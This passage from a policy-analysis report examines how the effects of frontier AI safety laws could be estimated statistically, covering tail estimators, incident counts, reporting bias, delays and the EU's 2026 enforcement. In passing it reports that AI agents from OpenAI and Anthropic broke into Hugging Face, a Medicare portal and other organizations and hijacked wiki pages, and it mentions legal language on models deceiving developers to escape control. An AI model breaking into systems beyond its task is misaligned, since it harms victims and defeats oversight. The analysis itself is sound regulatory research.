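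This works only if no unrecorded characteristic affects both a company's losses and its chance of being covered, which is a strong assumption when legislatures aim rules at the companies that worry them. Every kind of company must also have some chance of being covered and some chance of not being covered. If a law covers all the largest developers, there is no large uncovered developer to give extra weight to.

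Deuber and colleagues applied the method to the wages of 805 American men at age 30, of whom 432 had gone to college. They estimated that college raised wages at the 99th percentile and above, and raised them more at higher percentiles. We would expect fewer than one man in a sample of this size to earn above the 99.9th percentile. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*, used the same survey to estimate how the effect varied between people. The estimated effect was considerably larger in the Northeast and for people with high test scores, but differed little by family income. A similar analysis of AI losses could show whether a rule reduced the worst losses only at companies with weak security.

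When unrecorded characteristics do matter, the methods in Sasaki and Wang's paper on job training can help. They studied an experiment that offered training to people at random, though not everyone accepted. They used the offer as an instrument, so their estimates describe people who would train only if offered a place. Their approach also works for a regression discontinuity, which compares units just above and just below a cutoff. This would suit an AI law that applies only to companies above a certain size, if enough companies were near the cutoff. In simulations where the true effect was about 1, estimates at the most extreme 1% had a standard deviation above 10 with 2,500 units, and still about 0.4 with 10,000 units.

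The causal Hill estimator can also be inaccurate because it assumes that the tail follows a power law. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2026) instead fits a more flexible distribution above the threshold, which can also represent thin tails and outcomes with an upper limit. In one simulation with thin tails, this method's average squared error was about 11, compared with 245 for the causal Hill estimator.

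The study applied its method to heavy rain at 23 Austrian weather stations, comparing 1995–2020 with 1950–1980 and adjusting for differences in atmospheric circulation to isolate the effect of warming. The paper describes the effects on the 99th percentile of rainfall as consistently positive, but its table shows falls at six stations, three of them statistically significant at the 10% level. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, the adjustment has to account for everything else that changed over those decades.

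Another weakness of the causal Hill estimator is that its estimate changes when the same amount is added to every loss, with and without the rule, even though the rule's true effect stays the same. Suppose the records in the example above also included a $1 million annual audit cost for each company. The threshold becomes $2 million, and every loss above it is a smaller multiple of the threshold than before. If losses above the original threshold follow the power law exactly, the Hill estimates fall from 0.8 and 0.7 to about 0.53 and 0.45. The extrapolated losses become about $79 million and $46 million, so the estimated effect shrinks from −$125 million to −$33 million.

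Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, solve this problem by using each loss's distance from a lower threshold instead of the loss itself. They also extrapolate from the difference between two quantiles, so any fixed amount added to every loss cancels. But the estimate of the tail index then relies on fewer of the most extreme observations. They tested the method on simulated data.

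In *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data*, Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2025) estimate a policy's average effect when an extreme event occurs, such as how much infrastructure investment reduces the economic loss from a severe hurricane. They used synthetic and partly synthetic data. Their method assumes that the policy doesn't influence how severe the event is, which is reasonable for hurricanes. The method might suit a rule requiring companies to have emergency plans for attacks by outsiders, but not one meant to stop dangerous AI systems from being released.

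None of these studies used AI outcomes. Wages and rainfall are also much easier to study, because surveys and weather stations record ordinary values as reliably as extreme ones.

### How many severe events a study needs

Analysts can avoid extrapolation by counting severe incidents directly, but then they need enough incidents. Suppose severe incidents happen independently at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a rule halves that rate. The analyst compares periods of equal length before and after the rule.

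If the rule had no effect, each incident would be equally likely to fall in either period. If it halved the rate, there would be one incident after the rule for every two before it, so a third of all incidents would come after. The question is therefore how many incidents it takes to distinguish a share of 1/3 from a share of 1/2. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the total is about

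$$N=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\frac12\cdot\frac12}+0.84\sqrt{\frac13\cdot\frac23}}{\frac12-\frac13}\right)^2\approx 68.$$

That means about 45 incidents before the rule and 23 after it. The formula uses a normal approximation, and an exact test needs slightly more than 70 incidents in total.

If there were two severe incidents a year before the rule, the study would need about 23 years of data on each side of it. No AI system will stay comparable for that long. A shorter study would probably detect no effect. A drop from four incidents before the rule to two after it is a halving, but an ineffective rule would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time.

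Smaller effects are much harder to detect. Detecting the effect of a rule that prevented a fifth of severe incidents would require about 630 incidents in total. If a rule prevented all of them, six incidents before it and none after would be significant at the 5% level.

Adding a comparison group makes the study more credible but less precise, because the comparison group's counts are random too. If uncovered companies had as many incidents as covered ones before the rule, and had the same number after it, detecting the same halving would take about 290 incidents across both groups. Assuming that incidents are independent is also optimistic, because one flaw in a popular model can cause incidents at many companies in the same week. If such clusters double the variance of the counts, a study needs about twice as many incidents.

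### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so analysts may be able to study them instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, analyzes reactor events that could lead to core damage, although very few do. If near misses at AI companies happened once a week, a study could collect 68 of them in about 16 months.

This works if a fixed proportion of dangerous situations end in disaster, because a rule that halves the dangerous situations then also halves the disasters. But a rule can change the proportion, as in this invented example. People make 100 attempts a year to use an AI system for a serious attack. The developer's first safeguard stops 90% of them, and without a rule its final safeguard stops 90% of the rest. A near miss is an attempt that only the final safeguard stopped.

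| | Attempts | Near misses | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Rule that improves the final safeguard to 99% | 100 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Rule that halves attempts but weakens the final safeguard to 70% | 50 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The rule that improves the final safeguard reduces successful attacks by 90% but makes near misses more common. The other rule reduces near misses by more than half but increases successful attacks by 50%. That increase could happen if, for example, a company assigned fewer people to monitor the final safeguard once alarms became rare. Anyone relying on near misses to compare the rules would choose the one that increases successful attacks.

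Doctors made this error when treating heart attack patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Patients who stayed on the drugs died more than twice as often as those given the placebo.

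Irregular heartbeats were a surrogate, an outcome that researchers measure in place of the one they care about. A surrogate can predict an outcome very well and still be misleading about the effect of an intervention. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition. Once we know the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment must not help predict the final outcome. The drugs failed this condition because they affected survival in ways other than suppressing irregular heartbeats. The rules in the table fail it because they change how often the final safeguard works.

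Recording every stage at which a safeguard could have failed would help. In the invented case, an analyst who knew how many attempts reached the final safeguard and what share it stopped would see at once which rule was better. But estimating a very low failure rate takes many attempts, real attackers adapt to safeguards, and the incident records needed are poor.

Checking Prentice's condition also requires data on the final outcome. Researchers could detect the problem with the heart drugs because enough patients died. The AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 may be a precursor to much worse attacks, but nobody knows how often such a break-in would lead to catastrophe, or whether a given rule would change that frequency.

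### Catastrophes that have never happened

Some AI rules aim to prevent catastrophes that have never occurred, such as an AI system helping someone start a pandemic, so there are no events to count. If a rule cuts the true chance of a catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one rises from about 82% to about 90%, so a quiet decade is likely either way. Ten years without a catastrophe also can't rule out much higher rates, since the 95% upper limit is still about 0.3 catastrophes a year.

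Extreme value theory uses the harms that have happened to estimate larger ones that haven't, which assumes that the same process generates both. The everyday harms of AI include fraud, privacy breaches and bad advice, and a pandemic that AI helped cause would probably arise through a different process.

The extrapolation can fail badly when catastrophes have different causes from ordinary losses. Suppose ordinary yearly losses have a tail index of 0.5, and 100 of 1,000 companies again lose more than $1 million. Each company also has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion catastrophe through an unrelated process. About 82% of such samples would contain no catastrophe. From those samples, the analyst would estimate the 1-in-10,000 loss at about $32 million, when it is actually at least $10 billion. If a rule reduced ordinary losses but didn't change the chance of a catastrophe,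 the analyst would still estimate a large reduction in the worst losses.

Defenders of extrapolation can reply that, under fairly general conditions, the part of a distribution above a high enough threshold approaches one family of shapes, even if the losses have different causes. Some AI harms also plausibly have the same cause whether they are small or large. An AI agent that steals login details might do $10,000 of damage at one company and $100 million at another, depending mostly on what the details give access to. A rule that makes such thefts rarer should then reduce both small and large losses, so evidence from the smaller ones is relevant to the larger. Analysts can partly test an extrapolation by leaving out the largest recorded losses, forecasting them from the rest and comparing the forecast with the record. Without extrapolation, legislatures would have to rely on expert judgment,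 which also depends on assumptions about the tail, often unstated ones.

This is a good defense of modest extrapolation, perhaps to losses a few times larger than the largest on record, but a much weaker one for a catastrophe with a different cause. The theory doesn't determine how high the threshold has to be, and in the invented case it would have to be above all the ordinary losses, where most samples contain no data. Leaving out the largest losses tests the forecast only within the range of the records. Li and Castro-Camilo acknowledge that analysts can't learn the behavior of the extreme tail directly from the data. Deuber and colleagues prove their results only under a limit on how quickly the target can move beyond the data as the sample grows.

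A larger number of ordinary incidents would narrow the confidence interval but would not make the estimate more relevant to a pandemic. To estimate a rule's effect on pandemic risk, an analyst would need evidence about the steps that lead to a pandemic, such as whether an AI model gives useful help with a pathogen and whether its safeguards stop people from getting that help. The analyst could use the rule's date to estimate its effect on either of these, but estimating its effect on the chance of a pandemic would also require modeling everything else an attacker has to do.

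## What is not recorded about frontier AI

To estimate a rule's effect on safeguards or dangerous behavior, an analyst needs comparable records from before and after the rule. For frontier AI, most of these records are recent, narrow or private.

| Outcome | Who records it | Legal duty since | How complete | Can researchers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Developers, who report to regulators | August 2025 (EU), January 2026 (California) | High or unclear thresholds | Yearly totals from California starting in 2027 |
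| Near misses | Developers, in their own logs | Largely none | Unknown | Only if a developer discloses them |
| Safety practices | Developers | January 2026 (California) | No common standard | Yes, with redactions |
| Release dates by country | Developers, in scattered announcements | January 2026 (California), for a model's release date | Patchy | Yes, if they can find them |
| Internal use of models | Developers, in summaries for California | January 2026 | Only assessments of catastrophic risk | No |
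| Training compute | Developers, and outsiders who estimate it | August 2025 (EU) | Poor for closed models | Rarely |
| Capability | Developers and outside testers | None for comparable tests | Fairly good, but the tests change | Mostly |

### What developers have to report

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53, a frontier AI law under which developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. According to the statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report has to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal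 use of a model.

Researchers can't request these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Cal OES must produce a yearly summary with anonymized totals. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. By then the law will have applied for a year, so there will be no earlier total to compare with the first one. Each summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous summary, and those incidents may have happened much earlier. Unless the office adds more detail than the law requires, nobody will be able to calculate event-time estimates from its figures.

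The totals may be very small. Arnold and Llerena explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in at Hugging Face met all these conditions. A Cal OES official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Several break-ins of that kind could therefore happen in a year with a total of zero.

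The EU's duty is broader in one respect, because developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, but it appears to have published neither the reports nor a count. Outsiders learn about them from its answers to journalists. A spokesman confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed a report about its agents' activity on a German wiki, but would not say when it arrived (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026)). The Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require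 a report.

It is also unclear whether the EU's duty to report incidents covers models that only their developer can use. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in mainly on a research model it had never released. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission privately about their break-ins before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A count of formal reports could miss these private disclosures.

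Near misses leave even fewer public records. OpenAI has since said that the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in first appeared in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier (CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*). A study of near misses would count warning signs like this one, but the public learned about it only because the break-in led to an investigation. Warning signs that aren't followed by an incident are much less likely to become public, so relying on the known ones would make warning signs look more dangerous than they are.

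Records of safety practices are more accessible. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that large developers must publish a safety framework every year, though they can redact proprietary and security-sensitive details. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that gives the model's release date and summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk. But an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. If one company reports 12 safety tests and another reports 30, the second may simply have counted each part of a test separately.

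Compliance is hard to observe too. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, and California's attorney general would not confirm or deny any investigation. An analyst studying enforcement may therefore not know when it began.

A single release date doesn't show when people in each country got access. The studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban, for example, differ on whether Claude and Bard were available there in April 2023. An analyst who uses delayed European launches as an outcome has to collect the dates from company announcements and old web pages, and decide whether a waiting list or access for business customers counts as a release.

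California also requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). They are confidential, and even within Cal OES only staff with a specific need may read them. They might be very useful in an official evaluation, but nobody outside the government could repeat that evaluation.

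Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, would help analysts compare models of similar scale. Developers must document it for EU regulators but needn't publish it, and there appear to be no reliable public figures for the leading closed models of 2026. Training compute can't be worked out from financial filings either. Before its listing in November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That figure covers years of future capacity for both training models and serving customers.

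### When the law creates the record

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. This is a sensible aim, but it makes the law's own effect hard to measure, because the record changes on the day the law starts. Let $N_t$ be the true number of incidents in period $t$ and $r_t$ the share that developers report. The official count is $C_t=r_tN_t$, so

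$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}=\frac{r_2}{r_1}\times\frac{N_2}{N_1}.$$

Suppose that a new law prevents a fifth of incidents and also makes developers report many more of them.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share reported | 10% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 40 |

Suppose a law cuts incidents from 100 to 80 but also raises the share reported from 10% to 50%. The count of reported incidents would rise from 10 to 40. It would fall only if the reported share stayed below 12.5%. A comparison group doesn't fix this. If a state without the law had 100 incidents in both periods and 10% of them were reported each time, difference-in-differences would give an effect of +30, when the true effect is −20.

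The reports become more useful once the share of incidents reported is stable. If developers keep reporting about half of all incidents, a later fall from 40 reports to 20 would suggest a real improvement. California's reports could therefore help evaluate a later safety rule much better than they can evaluate SB 53, as long as the definition of an incident and reporting habits stay the same.

### Partial remedies

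Researchers can sometimes collect a baseline from before a law after it takes effect, because developers keep logs. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the review should cover about two months before it. If OpenAI searched every month in the same way and published monthly results, researchers would have a short baseline. But by November 2025, OpenAI already knew that SB 53 was coming, and the EU's reporting duty already applied. Incidents would also seem to begin suddenly that month to anyone who didn't know the search started there.

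The number of incidents a company finds depends on how hard it looks. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, while OpenAI's review covered billions, according to Stegmüller in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Comparing the two companies' raw incident counts would therefore mostly penalize the one that searched more. An independent auditor could avoid this by checking a random sample of each company's logs from before and after the law. If the auditor found eight incidents in a sample and the company had reported four of them, the reported share would be about 50%.

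Fixed definitions matter just as much. The activity on the German wiki could count as one incident, as 3,103 agents misbehaving or as 14,666 edits. The EU has separate duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the EU's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential data. This change would probably improve safety and make the record more complete, but it would also make earlier and later counts hard to compare. If officials applied both the old and new definitions for a year, analysts could tell how much of any increase came from the change.

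A source that doesn't depend on the legal duty can reveal how much the reported share has changed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If developers report $n_1$ incidents, victims independently detect $n_2$, and $m$ incidents are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}.$$

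Suppose victims detect 20% of incidents both before and after the law in the example above. Before the law, developers report 10 incidents, victims detect 20, and 2 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 100. After it, developers report 40, victims detect 16, and 8 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 80. The method correctly shows the fall in incidents even though the official count quadrupled.

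Real incidents would rarely satisfy the assumptions behind this estimate. Both lists probably overrepresent spectacular incidents, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The lists also have to be independent, but they may not be, because a victim may learn of a break-in only from the developer. And when so few incidents appear on both lists, chance can change the estimate greatly. If one incident had appeared on both lists before the law instead of two, the estimate would have been 200.

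Incident counts can be divided by usage, since more use gives AI systems more chances to cause harm. Anthropic's listing documents show revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months. First-quarter revenue was therefore about $4.7 billion. If the company's incidents had doubled from 10 to 20 between the first and third quarters, incidents per billion dollars of revenue would have fallen from about 2.1 to 1.2. But revenue is a crude measure of use, because prices change and some customers use the models in riskier ways than others. It also doesn't capture a developer's own tests, where the Hugging Face break-in began, and for which the number of agent runs would be a better denominator.

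### Incidents that surface months late

Most of the best-known break-ins and similar incidents of 2026 became public long after they began. The April date for Anthropic comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay from its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | 16 July | Days |
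| Claude models break into three organizations | From April | 30 July | Three to four months |
| OpenAI agents take over pages of a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | By early September | Up to 17 weeks |
| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | 24 September | 14 weeks |

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, which probably explains the short delay. The delay in the Medicare case was longer and built up in stages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents released by the Australian government. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the portal for public health insurance statistics early on 19 June local time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours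 later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later complained that there had been no notification until 10 September (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

A deadline like California's would have shortened this delay but not removed it. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, it would have had until 27 August, 69 days after the breach, to report it. Some incidents might never become known. OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach might not have been discovered without the company's email.

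Delays like these make the newest months look safer than they were, which makes any recent rule look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 incidents happen every month. A quarter become known by the end of that month, half by the end of the next, three-quarters a month later and all of them after four months. An analyst counts the known incidents at the end of August.

| | May | June | July | August |
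|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Known by the end of August | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

A rule with no effect starting on 1 July would appear to have cut incidents by 57%, from 35 in the two months before it to 15 in the two months after. A comparison group with the same delays would show the same percentage fall, so the error would cancel in a comparison of proportions. It would cancel in a comparison of absolute numbers only if both groups had the same number of incidents.

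Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases such as AIDS, because some cases reach health authorities months late. They correct for it by estimating from older cases the share $F(d)$ that becomes known within a delay of $d$. If $n_s$ incidents from month $s$ are known at time $T$, the corrected number is

$$\hat N_s=\frac{n_s}{F(T-s)}.$$

For August this gives 5/0.25, or 20, which is correct. But the correction also multiplies the noise. If incidents are independent, the standard error of the August estimate is about 9, so the effect of a rule that halved incidents could easily go unnoticed. Nor can the correction recover incidents that never become known, because $F$ describes only those that eventually do.

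A reporting law changes the delays. Suppose the rule has no effect on incidents but doubles the share that becomes known in the first month to 50%. The analyst knows of 10 incidents from August, divides by the old share of 25% and gets 40 instead of the true 20, so the rule appears to have doubled the number of incidents. OpenAI's review causes a similar problem because it uncovered incidents from many months at about the same time. Their delays depended on when the company decided to look, which past delays would have predicted poorly.

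The safest remedy is to wait until most incidents from the months being compared have had time to become known. Based on evidence from 2026, that takes at least four months, and longer if an incident has no victim who would notice it.

### Counting incidents from the news

Researchers who can't see official reports often turn to public databases. People submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, mostly with news articles as evidence, and editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Both cover many countries and include incidents from before the recent laws, and neither depends on a duty to report. They are useful for studying which kinds of harm occur, but risky as a measure of how often.

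$r_t$ now depends on journalists. Suppose 200 incidents happen every month and the press normally covers 5% of them. After a scandal, editors assign more reporters to AI and the share rises to 15%, so the database's monthly count goes from 10 to 30 even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. If a legislature passes a law at the height of the scandal and the press then loses interest, the count drops back to 10, and the law appears to have prevented two-thirds of all incidents. A law can also look harmful, because the count rises if journalists start looking for violations on the day it takes effect.

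A database that dates incidents by their first news article can also put them on the wrong side of a rule's start date. The Medicare break-in and the activity on the German wiki both happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, but both became public afterward. Counting them by publication date would make the weeks after enforcement began look worse than they were. Analysts should use the event date, even though this again leaves recent months incomplete.

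One way to check for changes in attention is to look at severe incidents separately, because a death or a large theft is likely to make the news regardless of how interested the press is in AI. If minor incidents triple after a scandal and severe ones don't, attention is the likelier explanation. This check needs enough severe incidents, and there may be too few involving frontier AI. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of articles about AI removes some of the effect of increased coverage, but it overcorrects if many of the extra articles are about product launches or share prices. Counting articles instead of incidents would be worse, since dozens of outlets may cover the same event.

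### Capability tests and share prices

Measures of capability don't depend on anyone admitting to an accident, but they have limits and their methods change. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a rule reduced the best model's true figure from 60 hours to 20, the tests might not detect the fall, because both figures are above that limit. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. An analyst who combined the old and new figures could mistake the correction for the effect of a rule that started that month.

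In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. Comparing models from before and after that date requires scores for all the models on the same version. Those scores may be impossible to get once a developer has withdrawn an old model.

Share prices are precisely dated and don't depend on incident reports, but the leading AI developers have only just begun to list their shares. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), although its share price also reflects its rocket and satellite businesses. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have listed.

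An event study whose estimation window runs from 250 to 30 trading days before an announcement can't include Anthropic until about November 2027. Even then, the window will cover an unusual year. The Tech Portal reports that most existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days, and that the co-founders and larger holders face restrictions for up to a year. When these restrictions end, heavy selling could move the price for reasons unrelated to the market or to any rule.

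Before the listing, an analyst could have used companies that own part of Anthropic as substitutes for it. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. A rule that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would reduce each stake by a little over $10 billion, too little to stand out at a company worth trillions.

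## Few developers and many events at once

Even with a record of every safety test and incident, an evaluation of a frontier AI law would cover only a handful of companies. Most become subject to the same laws on the same days, and they also went through the same scandals in the summer of 2026.

### What a handful of developers can show

Suppose a rule covers one of five comparable developers, and that developer improves more than the other four. The smallest p-value a permutation test can give is then 1/5, or 0.20. If a rule covers $k$ of $N$ developers, there are $\binom{N}{k}$ possible covered groups, and

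$$p_{\min}=\frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

| Developers | Covered | Possible covered groups | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 3 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

These figures are for a change in one predicted direction. If a change in either direction would count, they can double.

With three covered developers among eight, the test can reach significance, but a small improvement by just one covered developer can prevent it. Suppose the covered developers improve by 9, 8 and 3 points on some safety score and the others by 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The covered developers improved by 4.3 points more on average, but swapping the 3 for the 5 or the 4 gives two other groups with an even higher average, so the p-value is 3/56, or 0.054. For a t-test to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the rule's effect would also have to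 be very large, about two and a half times the standard deviation of the changes developers would have made anyway.

Running thousands of tests on each developer's models doesn't solve this. Let $\sigma_D$ be the standard deviation of whatever moves all of a developer's results together, such as a new head of security, and $\sigma_T$ the standard deviation of individual test results. With $m$ tests per developer, the variance of a developer's average change is

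$$\sigma_D^2+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{m}.$$

Running more tests shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma_D$ is 4 points, $\sigma_T$ is 20 points and each of the eight developers has 10,000 tests, the difference between the three covered developers and the other five has a standard error of 2.9 points. An analyst who treated all 80,000 results as independent would report a standard error of 0.15 points. For a difference of 1 point, that analyst would calculate a test statistic of almost 7, when the correct figure is about 0.3.

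Extra tests help much more when a rule covers only some of a developer's models, because comparing covered and uncovered models cancels out anything that affects the whole company.

### Did the Commission's new powers change anything?

The last row of the table is close to the situation in Europe, where most leading American developers sell their models. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. A researcher might want to know whether these powers changed how frontier developers behave.

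The researcher first needs an outcome that was recorded both before and after the date. Complaints to the AI Office don't meet this requirement. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler notes that the office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, so any count of complaints from before the launch would come from a different system. System cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, are a better source because they go back years. The researcher could score each card on whether outside experts tested the model before its release.

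The duties had already applied for a year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers had signed its code of practice, a voluntary set of instructions for complying, and were following it. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the supervision in that year as very cooperative. The study could therefore estimate only what the threat of fines added to a year of informal pressure. Developers also knew the date well in advance, so some of their response may have come before it.

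Without a comparable group of frontier developers that the regulation doesn't cover, the researcher can only use an interrupted time series, and the many other events that summer could also explain any change it shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 27 July | The EU's Omnibus enters into force |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organizations |
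| 2 August | The Commission's powers begin |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 24 or 29 August | The Commission sends its first information requests |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports a halt in outside cyber evaluations and a pause in riskier training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors |

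OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026) give the dates of the attack and the August pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that company's measures. The Associated Press covered OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* and the accord in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (both 2026).

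Even the date of the first requests is uncertain. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler gives 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August. The requests may well have gone out on Monday 24 August and become widely known on Saturday 29 August.

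Several of these events could have changed the researcher's outcome even if the Commission had done nothing. The attack gave every developer a reason to bring in outside testers, while Anthropic's halt in outside cyber evaluations reduced such testing for a few weeks. The pauses affected which models came out and when, and so which system cards exist. The accord is the biggest problem for this study because it commits six companies to outside auditors, which is very close to the outcome itself. The Omnibus matters less because, as Lawfare notes, its delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, though it could have freed compliance staff to work on them.

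The three weeks between the attack and the start of the powers do little to separate their effects. If a developer takes two months to arrange outside testing, its response to the attack appears in September, when a quick response to the powers would also appear.

Comparing models within each company would be better. Under the AI Act, general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The same scandal affected a developer's older and newer models, but only the newer ones came under enforceable duties in 2026. If documentation improved only for the newer models, that would suggest the enforcement powers were the cause, except that developers tend to neglect old models anyway. The 2027 deadline offers a fairer test because the old models' duties start then and the new models' duties don't change.

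If developers suddenly published many training-data summaries after August 2026, the increase would be easier to attribute to the enforcement powers, but it would be evidence about paperwork, not safety.

### What the Commission has done since

The first requests covered training-data summaries and also, according to Mondaq, safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Virkkunen confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models had received requests. In October, after a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel, OpenAI and Anthropic got questions about their agents' break-ins, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. They replied on 24 November, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports, and by early December neither had received a penalty.

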